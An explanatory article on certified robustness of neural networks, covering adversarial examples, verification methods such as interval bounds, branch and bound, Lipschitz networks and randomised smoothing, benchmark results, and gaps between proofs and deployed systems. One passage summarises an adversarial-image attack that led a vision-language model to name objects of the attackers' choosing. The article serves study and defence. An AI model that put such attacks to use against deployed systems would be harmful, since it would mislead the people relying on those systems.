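# Certified robustness of machine-learning components and what it guarantees for the whole system

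## What a certificate says, and about which part of a system

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof about one part of a machine-learning system, most often a single neural network. It proves that the network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated set, including untested ones. Researchers wanted such proofs because networks with excellent test scores turned out to fail on slightly altered images. But passengers and patients depend on a whole aircraft or medical device, and the network is only one part of it. How far a proof about the network supports conclusions about the whole system is a separate problem.

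A small example that researchers often study is a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxiing down a runway at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. The pictures come from a flight simulator. Software crops each one, converts it to greyscale and shrinks it to 8 by 16 pixels. A neural network uses those 128 pixel values to estimate p, the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, and θ, the angle between its heading and the runway. A formula then sets the steering angle, φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ. The aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture from a slightly different place. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) set out to prove that this aircraft stays on the runway. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) put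 the runway's edges at 10 metres either side of the centreline.

A component is one part of this arrangement with its own inputs and outputs, such as the perception network or the steering formula. The system is all the components together with the sensors (here, the camera), the surrounding software, and the physical process they act on (here, the rolling aircraft).

A certificate for the perception network might establish that, for one particular picture, no change of up to 1% in the brightness of any pixel moves the estimate of p by more than half a metre. This describes only how the network maps 128 input numbers to two output numbers. It does not establish whether the original estimate was right, and it does not cover the camera, the effect of a half-metre error on the steering, or the aircraft's position after sixteen seconds of such errors.

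The steering formula alone can determine whether a taxiing aircraft stays on the runway. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) compares controllers under worst-case perception errors. One keeps the aircraft on the runway. Another reacts more strongly to sideways displacement, over-corrects when the position estimate is off, and drives the aircraft over the edge.

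### Adversarial examples

The weakness that certificates address goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched, by optimisation, for a very small change that would alter the answer. They found one for every image in every network they studied, and a person could hardly see the difference. In one set of photographs the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. They named such inputs adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then flipped a classification by changing pixels by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store. Current models have the same weakness. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, altered photographs by at most 1.6% of the brightness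 range and tested Qwen3-VL, a language model that also takes images. In 38% of cases the model named an object of the attackers' choosing, confirmed its presence and denied the object that was really there. (They had full access to the model's internals and did not require the changes to survive image compression, so a real attack would be harder than the figure suggests.)

### Local robustness, and what "near" means

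Local robustness is the claim that no adversarial example exists near a given input. Write f(x) for the class that a network assigns to the input x, and d(x, x′) for the distance between two inputs. The network is locally robust at x with radius r when

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r.

The inputs x′ within that distance form the perturbation set. For a network that outputs numbers, like the one on the taxiing aircraft, the condition is instead that the estimates at x and x′ differ by no more than a stated tolerance.

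A radius means little unless we know which distance d it refers to. For example, an image with only two pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, might change from x = (0.50, 0.20) to x′ = (0.53, 0.16), so that the pixels differ by 0.03 and 0.04. The l∞ distance ("l-infinity", or max norm) is the largest single difference, 0.04. The l2 distance is the straight-line distance, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The images within an l∞ distance of 0.04 from x fill a square, and those within an l2 distance of 0.05 fill a disc. Neither shape contains the other. The square's corner at (0.54, 0.24) is outside the disc because its l2 distance from x is about 0.057, while the point (0.55, 0.20) is in the disc but outside the square.

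The gap widens with the number of pixels. If each of n pixels may change by r, the l2 distance can reach r√n, which for the taxiing network's 128 pixels is about 11 times r. Goodfellow and colleagues used a similar calculation to explain why tiny changes do so much damage. If a network's score were a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average size m, shifting every pixel by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, would change the score by εmn, while the l∞ distance would be only ε. In a greyscale photograph of 640 by 480 pixels, n is 307,200. Real networks are not weighted sums, but they argued that such networks behave enough like them to be vulnerable to the same kind of change, and the attack they built on that assumption worked.

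The definition compares the network's answer at an input with its answers nearby, not with the correct answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that if the model is confidently wrong at an input, a certificate there guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, instead include the correct label in their definition. That works on a test set with known labels, but not on a runway, where the correct label isn't available. Certified accuracy, the usual summary figure, also needs labels. It is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a stated radius. If a network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and 60 of those 90 have a certificate, the certified accuracy is 60%. The other 30 correct answers may also be stable, but their stability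 is unproven.

The certified radius of an input is the largest distance within which someone has proved that the output does not change. It can be much smaller than the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. Kwiatkowska and Zhang give the example of a "keep right" traffic sign for which the output is proved stable up to an l2 distance of 1.463. The best upper bound on the safe distance is about 3, so it is unknown whether an adversarial example exists between those two distances.

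In operation, the system never has the clean picture x, only the possibly altered x′ that it received. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) handles this by certifying around x′, over a set large enough to include x. For l2 and l∞, the same radius is enough because the distance between x and x′ is the same in both directions.

### Properties that are not about small changes

Some requirements concern whole regions of inputs. Kwiatkowska and Zhang write them as a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output, where f(x) must satisfy the postcondition whenever x satisfies the precondition. In "If the intruder is ahead, turn", for example, the precondition is a region of possible positions for the other aircraft, and the postcondition is that the network advises a turn. According to the workshop report *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the best-known examples concern ACAS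 Xu, a family of networks for keeping unmanned aircraft from colliding with other traffic. Local robustness is the special case in which the precondition is "within r of x" and the postcondition is "same class as x".

A miniature network from Kwiatkowska and Zhang illustrates what a proof looks like. Its last hidden layer computes two numbers, a and b, and replaces any negative result with zero. Its outputs are y₁ = a and y₂ = −2a − b. The property to prove is that y₁ ≥ y₂ for every pair of inputs between −1 and 1. Since a and b are never negative, y₁ is at least zero and y₂ is at most zero, so the property holds. This argument covers infinitely many inputs without running the network. Networks of useful size rarely allow such a shortcut, so researchers use a verifier, a program that tries to prove or refute a property.

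### Soundness, completeness and probability

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property. Either is trivial to achieve without the other, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and a program that always answers "proved" is complete.

Soundness matters more than completeness for safety, because an unsound verifier can issue false certificates. A sound but incomplete verifier can fail to certify an input that is in fact robust, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) illustrates, so the lack of a certificate does not show that an adversarial example exists. Brau and colleagues note that complete verification is NP-complete for networks built from the common ReLU unit (which replaces negative values with zero, as in the miniature above). In the worst case, the running time of existing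 complete methods grows exponentially with the size of the network.

The guarantees described so far hold with certainty for every input in the set. Others hold with a stated probability, which can refer to different things. In randomised smoothing, a program classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. The resulting certificate covers every input within a given radius, but it has a small stated chance of being wrong because the program estimates the vote from random samples. In other statistical guarantees, the probability refers to the inputs themselves. Such a guarantee might establish that a property holds for 99% of the pictures drawn from some distribution, in which case it may fail for the remaining 1%.

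That 1% adds up over time. In the taxiing benchmark, the steering angle changes once a second, so a sixteen-second run uses sixteen estimates. If each has a 1% chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad estimate in the run can be as high as 16% (about 15% if the errors are independent). One bad estimate won't necessarily steer the aircraft onto the grass. But the calculation assumes that the images during the run follow the distribution on which the 99% figure is based, and *Science of Safe AI* warns that such assumptions may not hold in practice.

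### Tests, proofs and official permission

A test that finds no failures is weaker evidence of robustness than a certificate, because it can miss the changes that cause failure. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to images of handwritten digits, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and two of their networks made no errors. Yet smaller, crafted changes, averaging 0.058 for one network and 0.065 for the other, made both networks fail on every image. The noise test missed these failures because adversarial examples are rare among random changes, although a deliberate search finds them easily.

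Unlike a component certificate, a test can be run on the assembled aircraft, with its real camera and tyres, and a single failure can refute a claim of safety. *Science of Safe AI* calls testing and simulation crucial for critical systems but acknowledges that they provide no formal guarantee.

The word "certification" can also mislead, because in aviation and medicine it usually means that an authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration or the Food and Drug Administration has approved a product for use. A robustness certificate is a proof, and no authority needs to be involved. Kwiatkowska and Zhang treat proofs as one tool within a larger process of safety assurance, which they think also needs regulation and clear accountability.

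### Four questions for every certificate

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, reviewed 74 publications and surveyed 128 practitioners. They argue that a robustness claim must specify what is being assessed, under what conditions, and what counts as acceptable behaviour. In a certificate, these are the component, the perturbation set and the proved property. Relating them to a working system raises four questions.

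1. Does the proved property match what the rest of the system needs? The certificate for the taxiing network limits the change in an estimate. The requirement that Katz and colleagues set out concerns where the aircraft is on the runway.

2. Does the perturbation set cover what the component will receive? Small independent changes to pixels describe noise. A runway camera also meets changes in lighting and skid marks, which Katz and colleagues mention, and the rain and fog that *Science of Safe AI* lists. Published work often gives little help here: *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of research on computer-controlled physical systems, found that guarantees rarely come with a statement of the sensing conditions they depend on.

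3. Is the analysed object the one that runs? Engineers commonly export a network into another file format before a verifier analyses it, and the analysis may assume exact real numbers where the on-board computer rounds. *TorchLean* (2026), a project that formalises neural networks in the proof language Lean, identifies both the conversion and the rounding as places where the two can drift apart.

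4. Did anyone analyse the interaction with the rest of the system? A limit on one estimate from one picture is an open-loop property, a property of a single run of the network. On the runway each estimate alters the steering and so the next picture, and a property of that whole course of events is a closed-loop property. Owotogbe and colleagues note that robustness failures can arise from interactions among components rather than from the model alone. An analysis of the interaction has to include the steering formula and the motion of the aircraft, and it has to specify the starting positions it covers.

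## An image classifier certified against small changes to its input

An image classifier computes a score for every class and picks the class with the highest score. The margin is that score's lead over the runner-up. A certificate has to show that the margin stays positive under every change in the perturbation set, usually an l∞ or l2 ball around the image. The proof has to cover all these changes at once because there are too many to check one at a time. Mu and Lim (2025) note in *Get Global Guarantees* that a single small image of a handwritten digit can have more than 10²⁰⁰ neighbours.

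### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation gives every pixel a lowest and a highest possible value and carries these pairs through the network, layer by layer. For a sum, it adds the two lowest values and the two highest. For a difference, it finds the lowest result by subtracting the highest second value from the lowest first value. The last layer gives a range for each class's score. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the picture has a certificate.

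The method is fast, but the ranges are often far too wide. Take a between 0.4 and 0.6, b between 0.1 and 0.3, and a network that computes

ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(a − b).

The output is always 0. Interval arithmetic puts a − b between 0.1 and 0.5, and the ReLU changes nothing because both ends are positive. The subtraction then gives a minimum of 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 and a maximum of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The bound [−0.4, 0.4] is sound because it contains 0, but it is nearly useless. It combines the lowest value of one term with the highest value of the other, which can't happen because the two terms are the same number.

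A real network has thousands of neurons that depend on the same pixels, so the slack builds up from layer to layer. Developers can reduce it through certified training, in which the loss function includes the worst margin that the intervals allow. This pushes the network towards weights that keep the intervals narrow, but usually makes it somewhat less accurate on unaltered pictures.

### Linear bounds

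Linear relaxation keeps formulas instead of plain numbers. In the example, a − b is positive throughout, so ReLU(a − b) is a − b. The output becomes (a − b) − (a − b), which is exactly 0.

The difficulty comes when the input to a ReLU can have either sign. Let b range from 0.3 to 0.7 instead, so that z = a − b lies between −0.3 and 0.3. The graph of ReLU(z) now has a bend in it, and no single straight line matches it. The method therefore traps the graph between two lines:

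αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 0.15.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The slope α of the lower line can be anything from 0 to 1. The output, ReLU(z) − ReLU(z), is then at most 0.5z + 0.15 − αz. With α = 0, the largest value of this bound is 0.3, no better than interval arithmetic. With α = 0.5, z cancels and the bound is 0.15. The same argument gives a lower bound of −0.15, so choosing α = 0.5 halves the range.

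A large network has many such slopes, and modern verifiers search for good ones by gradient ascent. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, does this on a graphics processor. The α in the verifier's name stands for these slopes.

### Branch and bound

The range is now [−0.15, 0.15], and the true answer is still 0. Splitting the problem by the sign of z gives the exact answer. If z is at least 0, both ReLUs output z, and if z is at most 0, both output 0. The final output is exactly 0 in each case.

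Branch and bound repeats this step. The verifier computes linear bounds for the whole perturbation set. If they are inconclusive, it picks a neuron whose input could have either sign, splits the problem in two, and computes tighter bounds for each half. It drops every piece in which the margin is certainly positive. The search ends when no pieces remain, the verifier finds a counterexample, or time runs out. With 30 undecided neurons there could be over a billion pieces (2³⁰), although good bounds eliminate most of them early. For small networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver, a general optimisation program that uses a yes-or-no variable to represent the state of each undecided ReLU.

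The annual competition gives an idea of how much the splitting contributes. In 2026 its organisers ran 13 verifiers on rented machines of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN came first, solving 94% of the problems with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting, produced 544 proofs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SuperSimple, because the designers of several image benchmarks had removed the pictures that simple linear bounds can certify.

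Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems. Its developers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, an AI coding tool, write it over two months.

The designers choose problems that are neither trivial nor hopeless for current tools, so the 94% is not the share of practical verification problems that are now solvable. Parameter counts are also a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for VGG-16, an image network with 138 million parameters, but some of those problems allow only a single pixel to change. It solved 123 of 200 problems for two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, where every pixel may change by one grey level.

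Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. It may have found a better method for that architecture. But the benchmark's designers had filtered out nearly all pictures with known adversarial examples, so a verifier that issued false proofs would be hard to catch there, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. Wrong answers are not rare among the entries generally. The organisers counted 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 58 for nnenum, although these figures include counterexamples that a tool announced and failed to supply. (Rounding in computer arithmetic is one way in which a verifier and the running network can come to disagree.)

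### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

Branch and bound is a way of trying to prove a property of a finished network. The alternative is to build the network so that the proof takes almost no computation.

A network computes a list of scores F(x) for each picture x. The network is L-Lipschitz in the l2 distance if moving the picture by a distance r never moves the list of scores by more than Lr. The constant L is therefore an upper bound on how much the network can amplify a change.

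A certified radius follows from this in a few lines. Suppose the predicted class leads by a margin m. For a rival to draw level, the gap between the two scores has to shrink by m. The shortest way to do that is to lower the top score by m/2 and raise the rival's by m/2, which moves the list of scores by √((m/2)² + (m/2)²) = m/√2. A change of size r cannot move the scores that far as long as Lr is less than m/√2. So the class cannot change within

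r = m / (√2 L).

With L = 1 and a margin of 0.5, the radius is about 0.35. Brau and colleagues give the same result for other distances, with a different constant in place of √2. They also stress that the certificate takes little computation, because the margin comes from one ordinary run of the network and no solver is needed.

The product of the individual layers' constants is an easy upper limit on L, but in an ordinary network it becomes very large. If each of 20 layers can stretch a change by a factor of 1.5, the product is about 3,300, and the radius in the example drops to 0.0001. Designers therefore use layers whose constant is 1, so that the product is also 1. They also want layers that don't shrink distances more than necessary, because shrinking reduces the margin between the scores. Orthogonal matrices meet both requirements because they rotate or reflect a vector without changing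 its length.

Keeping matrices orthogonal during training is slow, and for years it kept these networks small. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) introduced a method that takes less computation. Earlier methods constructed an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained numbers at every step, while LipNeXt's training program moves each matrix directly along the set of orthogonal matrices. An exact move requires a matrix exponential, which is slow to compute, but large models learn in small steps, for which the first few terms of the exponential's series are accurate enough. Once per pass through the data, the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

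They also had to replace convolution, the usual way of combining neighbouring pixels. They proved that, if the picture wraps around at its edges, a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only when it simply shifts the picture, possibly with a change of sign. So LipNeXt shifts some of its channels by one position and uses the orthogonal matrices for the mixing. The largest version has 2 billion parameters, whereas most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million.

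### Randomised smoothing

This approach doesn't work for large models with attention layers, because they have no simple Lipschitz bound. Randomised smoothing avoids the problem because it uses only the network's outputs, taking a vote over its classifications of noisy copies of the image. The program makes each copy by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value.

Suppose the classifier assigns class A to a noisy copy of picture x with probability p, where p is greater than one half. If an attacker moves x by a distance r, how far can that probability fall?

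The answer has to hold for any network with the same p, including the one that suits the attacker best. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on how well a test can distinguish two distributions, identifies that worst case. It is a network with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move, with A on the near side and another class on the far side. Only the noise along the direction of the move then matters, and this is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function. Since A has probability p at x, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away. After a move of length r towards it, the remaining distance is σΦ⁻¹(p) − r, and the probability of A is

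Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This stays above one half, and A keeps winning the vote, as long as

r < σΦ⁻¹(p).

*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives a slightly more general formula that also uses the runner-up's probability. It reduces to this one when the runner-up gets all the remaining votes.

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and the square root of that number is about 388. A change of length 1.16 spread evenly over the image therefore alters each value by about 0.003, or three quarters of one grey level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The same length can also take a single colour value from one end of the scale to the other. It can't turn a black pixel white, because that changes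 three values and has a length of √3, or about 1.73.

Because the program can only estimate p from a finite number of copies, it must use a lower confidence limit in its place. Even if every one of n copies gets the vote A, all that follows with 99.9% confidence is that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). This puts a ceiling on the radius, however stable the network really is. For σ = 0.5 the ceiling is:

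- 1.23 with 1,000 copies
- 1.60 with 10,000
- 1.91 with 100,000
- 2.17 with a million

So each tenfold increase in computing adds less to the radius than the one before. Raising σ increases the radius in proportion, but the noise soon obscures the picture and lowers p. The confidence level applies to each picture separately, so a program that certifies 10,000 pictures at 99.9% confidence could issue about ten false certificates.

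### What is achievable in 2026

The table lists recent results. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain 32 by 32 pixel photographs in 10 and 100 classes, respectively. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes at 64 by 64 pixels, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger photographs. The l∞ results come from certified training followed by branch and bound, and the l2 results come from LipNeXt.

| Dataset | Distance and radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Reported by |
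|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l∞, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | l∞, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | Ladner and colleagues |
| Tiny-ImageNet | l∞, 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | l2, 36/255 | 63.6% | 55.2% | Hu and colleagues |
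| Tiny-ImageNet | l2, 36/255 | 45.5% | 35.0% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | l2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | l2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

The l2 figures look better partly because the radii are small. An l2 radius of 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR picture, is about two thirds of a grey level per colour value, while the l∞ radius of 2/255 lets every value change by two whole grey levels. To cover all those changes, an l2 certificate would need a radius of about 111/255, just beyond the largest that Hu and colleagues report for CIFAR-10. Their certified accuracy at 108/255 is 55.8%, so the interval-trained network, with 66.0%, is still ahead on this task. LipNeXt is more accurate on unaltered pictures, by about nine points.

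Robustness at a larger radius reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for the two radii, and the one for radius 1 is 16 points less accurate on such pictures. It still clearly improves on LiResNet, an earlier Lipschitz network with a certified accuracy of 14.2% at that radius. At radius 36/255, the improvement over earlier work is smaller. LipNeXt, with 2 billion parameters and no synthetic training images, is half a point above the 40.7% that BRONet had already reached with 86 million parameters and additional synthetic images. Size seems to help when other things are equal. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the width of LipNeXt raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, while going from 64 to 128 layers added nothing.

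The l∞ results depend partly on computing time. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each picture, and on six networks it ran out of time for 2,994 of 60,000 pictures, which took about 35 days of machine time in total. A wider version of the CIFAR-10 network for radius 2/255 has a lower certified accuracy, 60.3%, but it also timed out on more pictures, 14.3% against 6.6%. If the networks were correct and robust on every picture that timed out, the wider one would reach 74.6% and the narrower one 72.6%, so it is unclear which is more robust.

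Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) are sceptical about recent progress in this line of work. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, they tuned old and new methods in the same way and found that the original interval-based training does substantially better than earlier papers reported, and that performance at larger radii has stalled. They recommend training networks that are easy to verify over spending more time on verification.

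Small differences between certification results can also come from chance in training. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten copies of a small network on handwritten digits, changing only the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Each copy classified about 99.5% of test digits correctly. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 digits for each copy, with an l∞ radius of 0.007. It certified 54.3 digits on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 across copies. For networks trained to detect frost in pictures of the surface of Mars, the standard deviation was at most 11.8.

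Le and Cao compare this with 11 papers on certified robustness, including *LipNeXt*. The largest improvements in those papers range from 2 to 10 percentage points, and none of the papers gives a confidence interval. Le and Cao's complaint about reporting is fair, but the comparison overstates the problem. Their ten networks had ordinary training, whereas the papers mostly concern networks trained or built for certification, which may vary much less. Certified robustness also drops steeply around the radius of 0.007, from 82% at 0.006 to 22% at 0.008, so small differences between networks have a large effect. Each proof concerns one particular set of weights, so the variance doesn't invalidate any certificate. But a developer who retrains a network has to verify it again and can't expect a similar result.

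### Certificates for every pixel

A vehicle's vision system must locate the road, which a single label for the whole image can't do. Semantic segmentation can, because it assigns a class to every pixel. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich et al., 2025) builds Lipschitz networks for this task and tests them on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes.

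Each pixel has its own margin, and so its own certified radius. Counting every pixel whose radius is below the attacker's budget as lost would be too pessimistic, because the attacker has to share one budget among all of them. Suppose three pixels have radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.45, and the attacker can change the picture by an l2 distance of 0.5. The attacker could flip any one of them alone, but can flip several at once only if the squares of their radii add up to no more than 0.5², or 0.25. The two weakest pixels use up 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, so the attacker cannot flip the third as well. For a whole picture, the same method adds up the squared radii of the correctly labelled pixels, starting with the smallest, until the next one would push the sum above the squared budget. The correct pixels left over give a guaranteed minimum for the share of the picture that the network still labels correctly.

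Massena and colleagues compute such a certificate in less than 0.1 seconds for a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. They found their method about 600 times faster than randomised smoothing, with comparable certificates. An elaborate form of smoothing that they cite needed 1,204 seconds and 153,600 noisy copies for one picture, which rules it out for a moving vehicle. Their bound is also pessimistic because it assumes that the attacker can produce any change of the permitted size in the network's output, when many of those changes may not correspond to any picture.

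### Wrong answers can have certificates too

Cullen and colleagues accept the mathematics of all these methods but object to what people infer from it. They point out that a certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest picture with a different class, whether or not the current class is right. Developers often describe it instead as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. An attacker who pushes a picture far enough past a class boundary gives the wrong class a large enough margin to be certified. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate on an incoming picture is no evidence that nobody has tampered with it.

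Their extreme example is a classifier that ignores its input and votes for the same class 75% of the time. Randomised smoothing with σ = 0.5 would certify every image at a radius of 0.34. They add that certificates can help an attacker, who can avoid searching within a known radius, and they recommend giving only trusted users access to the certificates.

Certified accuracy avoids most of this criticism because it counts only correct answers. The classifier that ignores its input would have a certified accuracy of only 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes, so its score would not make it look secure. LipNeXt's 22.4% on ImageNet means that, for at least that share of the test pictures, an attacker who changes the original by a distance of no more than 1 cannot cause an error.

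A certificate can still be useful in operation, where there are no labels, if there is a known limit on how far an attacker can move a picture. Suppose that limit is ε, and the system accepts only pictures with a certified radius of at least ε. The network then gives the original the same class as the picture that arrived, so any remaining error is one it would have made without an attack. An attack that turned a right answer into a wrong one with a certified radius of 0.3 must also have moved the picture by more than 0.3. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds for an attacker with a known limit. The disagreement is mostly about whether such a limit exists outside a benchmark. It is hard to see what would keep someone who can put a sticker on a road sign within an l2 distance of 1.

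*When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026) illustrates a different misunderstanding, with an example from outside image recognition. It tested programs that use EEG, the electrical activity that electrodes pick up from the scalp, to recognise which movement a person is imagining. In recordings from nine people, harmful changes of size 0.25, found by a search, cut the accuracy of EEGNet, a small neural network, by 25.7%. Yet the certificate "passed" for all nine. Two older decoding methods that don't use neural networks showed the same pattern.

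This certificate was only the Lipschitz inequality, which limits the movement of the scores to L times the size of the change. The inequality holds for any valid L, however large, so the test could hardly have failed. If L were 1,000, the inequality would allow a change of size 0.25 to move the scores by 250, and a margin of 2 would guarantee the class only up to a distance of 0.0014. A certificate that compares the movement with the margin, like the one derived above, could not have passed at 0.25 on any recording where the attack changed the class. Bindra notes that the inequality limits how far the output moves but does not guarantee a correct decision, so the result is not evidence against margin-based certificates. It does show that a true statement about a network can easily be mistaken for a safety guarantee when nobody checks which property was proved.

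### Disturbances outside the ball

Cullen and colleagues mention rotation and translation as attacks that the usual l2 and l∞ sets are unlikely to cover. Some simple calculations for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels show how far outside these sets real disturbances can lie:

- If a vertical edge between black and white runs the full height of the picture, moving the camera so that the edge shifts by one pixel changes 672 colour values from one end of the scale to the other. The l2 distance is about 26. Small rotations have a similar effect along every sharp edge.
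- Light fog that blends each pixel 10% of the way towards grey changes a value that was half the scale away from that grey by about 13 grey levels. If every pixel is like this, the l2 distance is about 19.
- A white sticker of 20 by 20 pixels on a black surface gives an l2 distance of about 35.

The largest ImageNet radius in the table is 1, and the largest l∞ radius is 8 grey levels. None of these disturbances falls within either radius. Increasing the radius to include them would not help, because an l2 ball of radius 26 around a photograph contains many pictures that show something else.

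Even a small norm ball can contain images whose correct label has changed. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) examines counterexamples found by the verifier α,β-CROWN. In one, the verifier altered a 0 so that the network read it as a 6, and the altered digit did look like a 6. The paper's manual check implies that 79 of 695 counterexamples (about 11%) were of this kind for one digit classifier with an l∞ radius of 0.03, and 35 of 615 (about 6%) for a CIFAR-10 network. The network was arguably right to change its answer in these cases, but the change counts as a failure under the definition of robustness. A norm ball also leaves out most of the disturbances that matter in practice.

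It is better to define the perturbation set by the disturbance itself, such as all pictures that a camera would take while turning by up to a given angle. Defences against stickers do something similar by allowing arbitrary changes within a small region. Two benchmarks in the 2026 competition take this approach. In MetaRoom, a camera in a room moves forwards or turns slightly, and the network has to keep recognising the same object. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 problems, with 93 proofs and 6 counterexamples. But the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree. The benchmark also describes each movement by the lowest and highest value that every pixel takes during it. The resulting set has the same weakness as interval bounds, because it includes combinations of pixel values that no camera position would produce. Some of the six counterexamples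 may be such combinations.

The other benchmark uses a learned image generator to slant handwritten digits. The generator and the classifier form one combined network, and the perturbation set is a small ball around the generator's input settings rather than around the pixels. Six verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, solved all 72 problems, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. The slant can be far larger than any pixel-based certificate would allow. But the proof covers only the slanted digits that the generator can produce, and whether these match the digits people actually write has to be tested empirically, since no verifier can establish it.

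## The same network as running code

The proofs in the previous section treat a network as a formula over the real numbers. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after almost every operation, so a certificate that is true for the formula can be false for the program.

### How the order of addition changes the answer

Double precision (float64) keeps 53 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, but just above that only every second one, so 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. Evaluated from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ therefore gives 0, but it gives 1 if the machine does the subtraction first.

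Neural networks usually run in shorter number formats. Single precision (float32) keeps 24 binary digits, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged. Half precision (float16) keeps 11, so the same happens at 2,048.

Each neuron adds up products of weights and inputs, often hundreds or thousands of them. A graphics processor splits this sum among many threads and then combines the partial sums. The order of addition depends on the chip and the software library, and can change between runs. Ten numbers can be added in over 34 million ways, even if a + b and b + a count as the same. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a protocol for checking neural-network computations up to a tolerance, lists scheduling and fusing several operations into one as further reasons why results vary.

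The file a verifier reads doesn't specify the order of operations either. Most verifiers take networks in the ONNX format. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that ONNX has no formal semantics and that its documentation describes convolution in one sentence, without a formula.

Rounding can break a mathematical property even in a single line of code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the function x / (1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of ReLU. Over the real numbers, SoftSign never decreases as x grows. In float32, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but the slightly larger input of about 15.000003 gives only about 0.9374999.

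### The theoretical network and the deployed one

For input x, the formula gives the output f(x), and the running program gives r(x; E), where the environment E includes the chip, the library, the number format and the order of operations. Certificates usually prove that the class given by f stays the same throughout the perturbation set. The system needs the same guarantee for r in every environment where the program might run.

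Careful arithmetic inside the verifier does not close this gap. Some verifiers that use interval bounds round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that their own rounding can't make a range too narrow. Suppose a neuron adds 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³. If such a verifier does the subtraction first, it gets the range [1, 1], which is correct for f. A machine that adds from left to right gets 0, outside that range. The range is only certain to contain the machine's result if the verifier follows the machine's order and number format. A verifier that doesn't know the order would have to allow for every possible order.

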